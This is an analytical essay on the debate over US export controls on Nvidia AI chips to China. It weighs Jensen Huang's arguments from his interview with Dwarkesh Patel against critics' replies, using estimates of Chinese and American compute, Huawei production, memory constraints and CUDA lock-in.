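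Huang impressed some listeners without persuading them. Lindzon said the interview had turned him into a fan, and called everything from minute 41 onwards a "total masterclass" in being a founder and chief executive. In Patel's transcript, the conversation turns at that point to why Nvidia doesn't run its own cloud business. Lindzon particularly liked Huang's rule of doing as much as needed but as little as possible, though he still leaned towards Patel on China. Calvin found Huang unconvincing but thought him a force of nature. Ball thought Huang's line about the "loser" premise was a great phrase, even though Huang had said it while losing ground.

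Kantrowitz pointed out that Huang has to keep up relations with the American government, China's leaders, his employees, the public and shareholders. He thought this might have stopped Huang from making the best case for exports, that they would spread American values through AI. Huang could hardly say so without annoying Beijing. Schneider also made allowances for Huang's "handicap" of having to speak carefully around investors, China and Trump.

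These audiences may also help explain the contradictions that so many critics noticed. Investors want to hear that nobody can match Nvidia's chips, whereas officials in Washington are more likely to approve sales if they think the chips will make little difference to China. Someone who tries to reassure both will end up making conflicting claims. A person with fewer obligations might therefore make a better case for selling. But having two audiences does not make Huang's own arguments sound, because two conflicting statements cannot both be right.

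**Patel's preparation.** Huang's critics gave Patel much of the credit for exposing the weak points. Stapp cited the exchange about China's share of world chip production, where Patel knew the relevant measure was flops, not the number of chips, and immediately said so. Stapp concluded that interviewers need some technical knowledge to challenge misleading talking points. The economist Alex Imas wrote that Huang had been giving interviews almost constantly for months and that this should have been the first question in every one.

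Schneider counted more than fifteen podcasts of at least an hour with Huang since October 2022, and said almost none seriously raised chips or China. He was especially hard on John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence who runs CSIS. Hamre joked about having an empty brain scan but did not ask Huang a direct question about the export controls. Thompson had asked about them, but Schneider complained that he mostly told Huang how much he agreed.

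Patel's interview was therefore one of the few times anyone had publicly pressed Huang on the subject, and people often argue badly when they first face persistent follow-up questions. But Huang had lobbied against the controls for years and must have heard most of the objections in private.

A few people criticised Patel as well. A listener commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website complained that the conversation went in circles whenever the two men disagreed. The listener said Patel should have restated Huang's position and asked him to confirm it, for example that selling chips would not speed up China's AI work because China could make as many itself. This could have produced clearer answers, because Huang would have had to accept the claim or give it up. *Adults and children* criticised how fast Patel talks.

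### Does Huang's commercial interest matter?

Miessler most bluntly accused Huang of arguing from financial self-interest. He adapted an old saying that it is hard to make people understand something when their pay depends on not understanding it. Huang, he wrote, rejects Amodei's view only because it would hurt Nvidia's business. Wildeford said Huang had written off billions, "so of course he opposes controls". Alperovitch went further and said Huang "blatantly admits" that his campaign is just about selling more chips.

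Huang made no such admission. He said repeatedly that he wanted to sell chips, but he also argued that America gains when developers around the world build on its technology. Kantrowitz considered that passage his strongest. Alperovitch may think this argument is only an excuse, but that is his own inference.

The accusation also explains less than Miessler thinks. Huang's pay may be why he believes what he does, but people without that incentive have reached similar conclusions. Thompson does not run a chip company, and he too wanted to let China buy H200s. Miessler himself accepts Huang's point about keeping other countries reliant on American technology.

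Supporters of the controls can have commercial interests too. When Huang complained about helping "that one company", he apparently meant Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would be stronger if they had more compute. Mowshowitz answered that the same reasoning applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that Anthropic mostly doesn't use Nvidia's chips. Anthropic still has an interest even if other companies might benefit too, so anyone who dismisses Huang's case because of Nvidia's profits would also have to dismiss Amodei's case for the controls.

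Wildeford handled the problem better than Miessler or Alperovitch. He mentioned Huang's motive in one sentence and then answered four of Huang's arguments, including the claim about the hardware that trained Mythos.

A speaker's interest still helps readers decide which claims to check. MBI Deep Dives gives a good example from earlier in the interview, before China came up. Patel suggested that large customers could save money by having their own chips designed, because Nvidia's profit margin is so high. Huang replied that they would save little, because Nvidia's margin is about 70% and margins on custom chips are about 65%.

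The two percentages apply to different amounts, and the analyst was sure Huang knew this. Nvidia earns its margin on the whole chip, while a company such as Broadcom, which helps customers design their own chips, earns its margin only on its own contribution because the customer pays the chip factory and memory makers directly. In the analyst's example, a chip with $6,000 of components costs $30,000 from Nvidia but about $14,000–15,000 through Broadcom, including Broadcom's margin of roughly $8,000. The customer saves about half the price, but must also pay its own engineers and buy enough chips to make that worthwhile.

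Huang's figure for China's share of mainstream chips misled listeners in much the same way. In both cases, they had good reason to be suspicious of Huang because he sells chips, but they needed the right measure to find the mistake.

Other claims are very hard for outsiders to check. Schneider was surprised that more AI companies had not publicly supported limits on chip sales, and suspected that some feared Nvidia would give them fewer chips if they did. Huang had told Patel that customers wait their turn for orders, but Mowshowitz did not believe this.

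Kantrowitz noticed that when Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos on fairly ordinary hardware, he was also telling customers that they might not need Nvidia. But Huang had something to gain from the remark in Washington, because it supported his argument that China could do without Nvidia too. It therefore doesn't deserve the extra trust that people often give to statements that harm the speaker.

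Schneider explained Huang's position by Nvidia's history rather than by money. For decades, Nvidia sold chips to gamers and later to people mining bitcoin, and had almost no reason to deal with Washington. It also relied on an international supply chain that needed peace in East Asia. Schneider thinks Huang saw himself as giving the world a useful tool and has never really faced its military uses. He still holds Huang responsible, calling this a "willful blind spot", and cites as an example Huang's claim to the television host Fareed Zakaria that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips to build its military. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, have found Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware, which show that the military wants the chips but not necessarily that it needs them.

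In October 2026, *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) covered a report, based on accounts from US officials, that Huang had met several times with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset who worked at the cloud company Megaspeed. The April commentators knew nothing of these allegations, and their complaints about motive concerned Nvidia's sales. Thompson agreed with Huang on the H200 but wrote during the scandal that Huang's influence would "never be the same".

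### Ball's complaint about a monoculture

Ball was disappointed by Huang's performance because he wanted someone to make a good case against the controls. He described AI policy as a "monoculture" on the subject, in which young researchers find it almost impossible to be taken seriously unless they support the controls. Ball calls himself an accelerationist, meaning that he is excited about AI and wants it to advance. He thought the interview showed how inconsistent and how rarely tested his own side's usual talking points were, especially after they had passed through corporate communications and mass politics.

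Mowshowitz replied that some debates look one-sided because one side is right. He said he would expect this when the two positions amount to "Make everyone else worse off so I can make more money" and "No". He added that the first position often wins anyway, because the people who profit care a great deal and everyone else loses only a little. He agreed that people should hear good arguments against the controls, if any exist.

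Mowshowitz's description of the two sides assumes an answer to the question they disagree about. Huang claims that selling chips makes America better off, and Mowshowitz has to show that this is false before he can treat the dispute as private profit against the public good. He makes that case elsewhere in the post, but a reader who is not convinced has no reason to accept his explanation of the consensus.

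Ball and Mowshowitz could also both be right. The evidence may favour the controls while researchers who doubt them still suffer for saying so. Fewer people would then work on the argument against the controls, and its public version would be weaker than it could be. Huang's failure would result partly from the monoculture, although Nvidia can afford to hire as many researchers as it likes to develop a better case.

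Ball was describing policy researchers, not the government. The Trump administration had already moved to allow H200 sales by the time of the interview, against the advice of many of those researchers.

The number of verdicts against Huang is therefore a poor guide to whether the controls are right. Mowshowitz chose which posts to quote, and said that readers could find more defenders of Huang by following the threads. The critics also repeat one another's arguments. Wildeford and another commentator, Theo Bearman, both cited Huang's remark that China has fully powered data centres standing empty as a reason to keep chips away from China. All the assessments in the table are in English, and none is by a Chinese official or company.

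The verdicts of people who might have been expected to side with Huang are better evidence that he argued badly than posts from people who already disagreed with him. MBI Deep Dives, which is mainly interested in how companies compete, began with a slight preference for selling chips to China and came away unconvinced. Ball wanted a stronger case against the controls and did not hear one. However, neither said that the controls should stay.

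## Does China already have enough computing power?

When Patel raised the danger of China training and running a model like Mythos, Huang answered that China already had more than enough compute to do so. If he is right, the chip controls cannot prevent that danger and mainly cost Nvidia sales. Huang argued that the hardware behind Mythos is ordinary, that China has a large chip industry, that its cheap power and empty data centres would let it run many older chips together, and that its researchers' algorithms could make up any remaining shortfall. In Patel's transcript, Huang also says that Chinese 7nm chips are "essentially Hopper", the generation on which AI companies trained most of today's models, and that Huawei had just had the biggest year in its history.

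China can combine only the chips it has made or bought, so most of the dispute is about how many AI chips it has.

### Counting chips and counting compute

In the post that Mowshowitz collected, Stapp argued that China's 60% share of mainstream chips is not a share of computing power. Manufacturers make these chips on older process nodes for products such as cars and household appliances, so the figure is little evidence of China's AI computing power.

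Counting only AI chips would still mislead, because some are much faster than others. Analysts usually convert them to "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, so Huawei will make about a fifth of the combined total. But Huawei's chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's share of their compute under 4%.

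Huang's "millions" of Huawei chips also looks too high. Epoch puts Huawei's output for 2025 at 800,000.

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, the links between chips, or software. Epoch thinks Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger than this measure shows, because its CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

### Smith's price test

Smith asked why AI companies would pay Nvidia's prices if cheap older chips worked just as well. Nvidia's profit has reached as much as $120 billion a year, mostly from AI chips. He concluded that the chips must give their owners an important advantage, and that American companies gain from having them when Chinese companies do not.

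Huang has a reply, which he nearly gave in the interview. Power is scarce in the United States, so a company with a fixed supply of electricity will pay a great deal for the chips that do the most work per watt. A Chinese company with electricity to spare has much less reason to. On this account, Nvidia's prices partly reflect how scarce power is in America, and older chips could still do the same work elsewhere.

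This answers Smith's question but leaves Huang with two problems. One is that Huawei's chips are not especially cheap for what they do. No authoritative price exists for the Ascend 950DT, the better of Huawei's two main 2026 chips, so Epoch assumes about $20,000 for it and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips are level on memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's is more competitive for work limited by memory bandwidth.

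The other problem is supply. Huang said that abundant energy "makes up for chips". Cheap electricity does let a buyer tolerate inefficient chips, but only if the buyer can get more of them. Mowshowitz asked why China's fully powered data centres are sitting empty if the country has all the chips it needs.

Smith also pointed out that Huang described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute", and took this as close to an admission that the earlier claim was wrong. The remark contradicts Huang's statement that China has plenty of compute, but it doesn't quite contradict the claim about a threshold, because a laboratory could have enough to train one dangerous model and still be short of compute for everything else.

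### Matching 100,000 H200s

Suppose a Chinese company wants the equivalent of 100,000 H200s but can buy only Huawei's Ascend 910C. At Patel's ratio of a third to a half of an H200 per chip, it would need 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

His ratio is less favorable to Huawei than Epoch's. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch, Cottier and Bye (2026) rate the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so by their rating 1.3 of Huawei's chips would match one H200. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, about two weeks before the interview.

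| Basis of comparison | 910Cs per H200 | 910Cs needed | Share of all 910Cs sold by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's "half" | 2 | 200,000 | 22% |
| Patel's "third" | 3 | 300,000 | 33% |
| Cottier and Bye's rating for arithmetic | 1.3 | 132,000 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 150,000 | 17% |

In the last row, the H200 moves 4.8 terabytes per second between memory and processor, and the 910C moves 3.2. The shortfalls in arithmetic and bandwidth do not multiply, because a chip's speed on a given job is limited by whichever is slower. The buyer therefore needs only enough chips to cover the larger shortfall, and slow memory adds very little to the cost in this example.

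It adds much more with other chips. About half of Huawei's 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, which moves only 1.6 terabytes of data per second. Three of them match an H200 on bandwidth, but it would take about 14 to match Nvidia's new Rubin chip, which moves 22 terabytes per second. Patel's guess of an almost tenfold gap was therefore reasonable for the newest hardware, but not for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington had agreed to license.

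On memory, Huang answered that Huawei could link its chips together. Linking chips does combine their bandwidth, and Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in large linked systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system due at the end of 2026 will join 8,192. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. The system works well only if software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Some popular model designs suit this system because they spread a model's parts over many chips and send very small messages between them.

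But memory is Huawei's scarcest component, and each chip it adds to compensate for slow memory needs memory of its own.

China can assemble the equivalent of 100,000 H200s. By Patel's ratio, that would take 200,000–300,000 Huawei 910Cs, or about half to 70% of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia makes chips with the same total arithmetic capacity in less than two days.

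### Five times, ten times or a hundred times?

In the interview, Patel said America has ten times as much compute as China, and Huang said it has a hundred times as much. Published estimates differ just as widely, mostly because some compare each country's installed compute and others compare what manufacturers produce in a year.

Estimates of installed compute are fairly close. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch figures that give the United States about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, and a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one.

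Estimates of annual production show a much wider gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress, where Stapp works, has estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times. If Huawei could use only high-bandwidth memory made in China, Epoch's 25-fold gap would grow to almost 200-fold.

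| Source | American advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, cited by Tao | About 5 times | Installed AI compute |
| Freedom Frequency | About 7 times | Installed compute |
| Parrack | About 9 times | Installed AI compute |
| RAND, cited by Tao | Up to 10 times | Installed high-performance clusters |
| Patel | 10 times | Unclear: he mentioned both what China produces and what it has |
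| Institute for Progress | 21–49 times | A year's production |
| Somala and Bye | About 25 times | Nvidia's and Huawei's production in 2026 |
| Huang | 100 times | Compute in the United States and "anywhere else in the world" |
| Epoch AI | Almost 200 times | The same companies, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |

China has more compute installed than its own production would suggest because it bought Nvidia chips for years, including those designed to fall just under the American export limits. Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is also different from comparing the two countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, Google and Amazon have their own chips, and Huawei has Chinese competitors such as Cambricon. But if production stays this unequal and China imports little, the gap in installed compute should widen as old chips wear out.

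Imports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By Epoch's figures, those chips would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year.

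Huang's hundredfold figure is far above every estimate of installed compute. Mowshowitz pointed out that it also weakens Huang's case, because even a tenfold gap makes it hard to argue that China doesn't need more compute.

**Before the controls.** Mowshowitz claims that China had about as much compute as the United States before the controls and now has a tenth as much. The current figure is consistent with the higher estimates of installed compute. He gives no source for the earlier figure, and all the estimates in the table date from long after the controls began in October 2022. Checking the earlier figure would require an estimate for early 2022 made with the same method.

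Even if the two countries were once level, the controls might not explain the whole change. ChatGPT appeared the month after the first controls, and American companies then greatly increased their spending on data centres. Without the controls, China would still have fallen behind unless its companies had increased their spending just as fast.

### What the equipment controls do

China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei without EUV machines. Its older equipment needs extra passes to make each chip, and every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from the same machines. According to Epoch, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

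Manufacturing defects waste more silicon on large chips, because one defect can ruin the whole piece. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C. Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950, and it shrank each of the chip's two pieces of processor silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch thinks Huawei probably did this to get more usable pieces. As a result, the 950 is slower at 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C, with about half the speed of an H100 compared with the 910C's three-quarters.

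In 2026, however, memory limits Huawei's production more than processors do. Huang was therefore half right when he told Patel that China had "plenty of logic", meaning processors, and plenty of HBM2 memory. Most of the memory came from abroad. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Huawei's remaining Samsung memory was largely an improved form of HBM2. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

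Epoch uses industry estimates that China's main memory maker, CXMT, will expand from starting 5,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it had no other source of memory. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China supplies to Huawei that year would raise that figure to about 11%.

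This is why Smith calls the "stunning success" of the equipment controls the only reason anyone is debating the chip controls. With EUV machines, China would have much less use for Nvidia's chips. Both sides therefore depend on the equipment controls, since Patel claims that China is short of compute and Nvidia's hopes of large Chinese sales depend on that same shortage.

"Only" goes too far, though. The ban on high-bandwidth memory covers a finished product, and it currently limits Huawei more directly than the lack of EUV does. Nvidia's lead also comes partly from design. Epoch finds that the B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950, although the process Nvidia uses for Rubin, its next generation, is only about twice as dense as SMIC's best. Some of the remaining gap comes indirectly from SMIC's older process, for example through Huawei's smaller pieces of silicon,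 but some comes from engineering. Huang similarly told Patel that better transistors explained only a small part of Nvidia's recent gains.

China is trying to make its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch expects China to develop advanced lithography after 2030. Even with a working machine, China would still need many of them running reliably to supply a factory.

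In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. Even after that large increase, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Much is uncertain over that period, especially how quickly Chinese factories will learn to make advanced memory without waste.

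### Electricity and empty data centres

Huang's argument about electricity was well supported. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's enormous expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap in AI.

His claim that China has data centres standing empty is more doubtful. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Dylan Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses the research firm SemiAnalysis's mapping of more than 1,000 Chinese facilities. It calls the belief that "China is empty" a lazy assumption, and notes that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counts just over 24 gigawatts in China, compared with 56 in the United States. China therefore has a little over 40% of America's data centre capacity, but only about a seventh to a ninth of its AI compute by the 2026 estimates. The comparison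 is rough because not all of these buildings are for AI, but it suggests that China is shorter of advanced chips than of places to put them.

Cottier and Bye studied one site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each roof in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the buildings could remove and therefore how much computing equipment they could hold. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

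By November 2026 they thought the site was running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range for that estimate is 36,000 to 141,000. They know of only two Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

The site's history gives some support to both Huang and his critics. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records that one building was almost structurally complete in February 2025 but not in operation until May 2026. Some of its cooling towers were missing for part of that time, so a lack of chips may not have caused the delay. Companies reportedly use about 76% of the server racks in the wider Horinger area, so there is spare room, as Huang said, but most racks are in use.

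*GT Economic Investigates* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes another large system, a cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards that had been running for more than a month by late August. The number of cards alone isn't enough to judge its computing power. According to the article, the cluster could meet 5–10% of China's demand for AI output if used only for inference. At that rate, China would need one to two million such cards to serve its existing users, and more for training. For comparison, Huawei's entire output for 2026 is about 1.5 million chips.

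### Running and training models on Huawei chips

The best recent evidence for Huang is that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, now depends on Huawei's chips for part of its everyday service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported on 2 December that DeepSeek was handling substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token (a word or word fragment), and the model then produced about 138 tokens per second for each user.

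Those responses are fast partly because of caching. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input, and the system had already processed and stored most of them from earlier requests, which saved a great deal of computation. DeepSeek's figures show that Huawei's hardware can run a commercial AI service well, but they do not include how many chips it used, so they do not show whether China has enough of them.

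Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks with few failures. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also blames Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model.

Other companies have since reported more success. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it used a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips to train a large model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). If the claim is accurate, the failure with R2 is a poor guide to what Chinese hardware can do now. Epoch finds that Chinese laboratories increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

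### Can better algorithms make up the difference?

Huang argued that China's researchers matter because better algorithms can provide a tenfold gain, while better transistors provide only about 25% a year.

Anthropic's chief science officer has since supported part of this. Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

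This makes Huang's remark about Mythos more plausible than it seemed in April. Wildeford had called it "just plainly false", arguing that Mythos has about ten trillion parameters and that Anthropic trained it on Amazon's Trainium chips, which are much better than anything Huawei makes. His objection is mostly about the type of hardware. Huang may have been closer to the truth about the amount, but Kaplan wrote about most models and did not say that Mythos was one of them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could well have used more.

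Kaplan also wrote that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements fit together because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They have to test each idea by training models with it, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

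If China had as much research labour as the United States but a ninth of the compute for experiments, its software would improve at (1/9)^0.45, or about 37%, of the American rate. To keep up, it would need roughly six times as much research labour as the United States. Huang put China's share of the world's AI researchers at half, which is far less than six times the American number. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the exponents are one modeller's estimate and Chinese laboratories can also copy methods that others publish.

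Some algorithms are also more useful to those with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a technique in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model, might make a small training run 10% more efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Huang had named this technique as an example of progress that did not depend on hardware.

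Algorithms do reduce the hardware a given model needs, and this is where his claim about a threshold is strongest. Horinger can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or half that on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the whole site trained one model at 30% of its 16-bit peak speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. It would need almost five months for 3 × 10^26, the figure Nesov used for another of Anthropic's most powerful models. Both calculations assume that Huawei's software could keep more than 100,000 chips working together for that long, and that Chinese researchers knew Anthropic's methods. They also leave out the experiments before the final training run and the compute needed to serve the model afterwards.

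## Would selling Nvidia chips keep China on American technology?

Huang's other main argument was that selling chips to China would strengthen the United States, because Chinese developers would keep building AI for Nvidia's platform and their models would spread its use abroad. This argument does not depend on how much compute China already has. If he is right, export controls harm America much more than Nvidia's lost sales alone would.

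### Huang's case for selling

Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that developers are the most important thing Nvidia has. CUDA attracts programmers because it has many users and is reliable. Huang said that when a program fails on CUDA, the mistake is probably in the programmer's own code, not in the software underneath. Each new developer makes the platform a little more attractive to the next one, and Huawei would benefit in the same way if Chinese developers moved to its chips.

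The argument also applies outside China. Huang said that China contributes more open-source software and open AI models than any other country, and that it still builds them on Nvidia's hardware. Anyone can download an open model, but if its developers tuned it for Huawei's Ascend chips, a company in Africa or the Middle East without engineers to adapt it will get the best results on Ascend chips. Huawei would gain foreign customers, more developers and money for its next generation of chips.

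Huang's argument for competing in China did not depend on Nvidia winning there. "If we lose it, we lose it," he said. "But why do we concede it?" Nvidia would certainly lose its customers there to Huawei if it stayed out.

Kantrowitz and David Sacks made broader versions of the case for exports. Kantrowitz thought they would spread American values through AI. Sacks expects American models and applications to follow Nvidia's chips into China because, as Mowshowitz explains the argument, all three form one technology stack.

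Both versions are weaker than Huang's. A chip runs whatever model its owner loads. Huang himself says Chinese laboratories became the largest source of open models while using Nvidia hardware, so Nvidia's dominance did not bring American models with it. Mowshowitz points out that Nvidia chips in China would use Chinese electricity to run Chinese models for Chinese applications. A sale would win America only the chip layer of Huang's five-layer cake. Kantrowitz's version also concerns exports worldwide, and Nvidia can make most of those without selling to China.

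### Can sales matter and still cost nothing?

Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei and that China would do the same things without Nvidia. The conflict is easier to examine as a sum:

China's extra compute = compute in the Nvidia chips sold − compute in the Chinese chips that those sales displace.

Suppose Nvidia sells China 100,000 H200s. If Huawei's sales then fall by the same amount of compute, China's total stays the same and more of its developers use CUDA, so the sale helps Nvidia's platform without harming American security. If Huawei sells as much as before, China gains the full 100,000 H200s, and its developers use both platforms.

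Both of Huang's claims can therefore be true, but only if Huawei can make enough chips to replace Nvidia's and makes fewer when Nvidia is in the market. Buyers must also prefer Nvidia's chips for some reason other than compute. Huang gave one when he said his chips are better because they are easier to program. Even then, the sales would help the buyers slightly, because chips that are easier to program save engineers' time and sit idle less.

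Mowshowitz says these conditions do not hold, because Nvidia and Huawei can both already sell every chip they make. Selling an Nvidia chip to China therefore takes it from another buyer, so Nvidia's worldwide user base does not grow. Huawei loses no customers, so China's compute rises by the full amount of the sale. He allows for exceptions if Nvidia makes chips that only China would want, or if production eventually grows until chips are no longer scarce.

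The Institute for Progress made a similar assumption in an estimate that Smith quoted in January. It calculated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut America's advantage in compute produced during 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. The exports could not shrink it that much if they mostly displaced Huawei's chips.

Prices also suggest that Huawei's chips are a poor substitute. Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay that much if twice as many Huawei chips could do the same work.

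Huang's best defense is that selling chips today might add to China's compute in the short run but slow Huawei in the long run, by taking away some of the customers and revenue it needs to expand. This is coherent, but it means giving China more compute now for a benefit that may come in several years, and Patel was worried about exactly those first few years. The argument also depends on the Chinese government allowing Nvidia to take business from Huawei.

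### How hard is it to leave Nvidia?

Patel's main example of a company that had avoided lock-in was Anthropic, which uses three kinds of chip. He also mentioned that OpenAI writes its own low-level programs in Triton, a programming language whose programs can be compiled for chips from companies other than Nvidia.

Huang answered that models don't run better elsewhere. Earlier in the interview, he had called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that Google's and Amazon's chips would have had no growth without it. He also said that Nvidia had contributed a large part of the technology underlying Triton.

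Mowshowitz accepts that a model loses some efficiency when it moves to a different chip, but thinks the loss is usually moderate. He also points out, where Huang blurred the distinction, that a model may use a Huawei chip more efficiently and still run faster on Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chip is much more powerful. And he expects AI to do more and more of the adaptation. Someone only has to adapt a popular open model once, and then every company in the Middle East can download the result. This is a good answer to Huang's worry about customers who have no engineers, though it is weaker if Gavin Baker is right that developers increasingly design each model around one system.

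Patel's other examples were Tesla and Apple, whose success in China had not held back Chinese rivals. Huang's reply that drivers can easily change brands is a fair answer about Tesla, but he said nothing about the iPhone. That is a harder case for him because phones have their own operating systems, developers and apps.

Wildeford, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, thought the comparison with x86 and Arm was Huang's strongest argument but that it worked against him. He wrote that the world is already locked into CUDA, so selling more chips to China adds nothing to the lock-in. He overlooks that developers who cannot buy new Nvidia chips have to learn to use something else, which weakens the lock-in over time.

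DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips shows that leaving Nvidia was difficult. Yet by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving many customers on the Ascend 950, so lock-in had only delayed the move. Huang predicted roughly this would happen if Nvidia left the market, but it also shows that a determined Chinese laboratory can switch. Nvidia's hold would then last only as long as Chinese companies wanted to buy its chips and were allowed to.

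CUDA may also survive in China without Nvidia's hardware. A reader who had been studying Chinese companies' share-listing documents commented on Smith's January post that Moore Threads, a Chinese graphics chip maker, calls CUDA "not easily surpassable" in its filing. According to the reader, the company has stopped trying to beat CUDA and built a tool that helps customers move their CUDA programs to its own chips. A tool like that weakens the protection Nvidia gets from a large library of CUDA software.

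### What Beijing allowed in 2026

Several critics had predicted that China would not let itself become dependent. Smith quotes a Wall Street Journal article from before the interview, in which Alperovitch called self-sufficiency in technology "a Xi Jinping mandate". Alperovitch expected Chinese companies to use Nvidia's chips while they could get them, keep investing in Huawei's, and drop Nvidia once Huawei's were good enough. He also expected the government to limit imports of Nvidia's chips if Huawei ran short of customers. Smith added that Americans who openly say they want to keep China "hooked" give its leaders a reason to refuse.

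Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing that if Beijing blocks Nvidia whenever its sales would hurt Huawei, "you only get to make sales that are a mistake," because the remaining sales help China without weakening its chip industry.

The events of 2026 mostly fit these predictions. Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies could not use the chips anywhere without breaking one government's rules. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that the American terms required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

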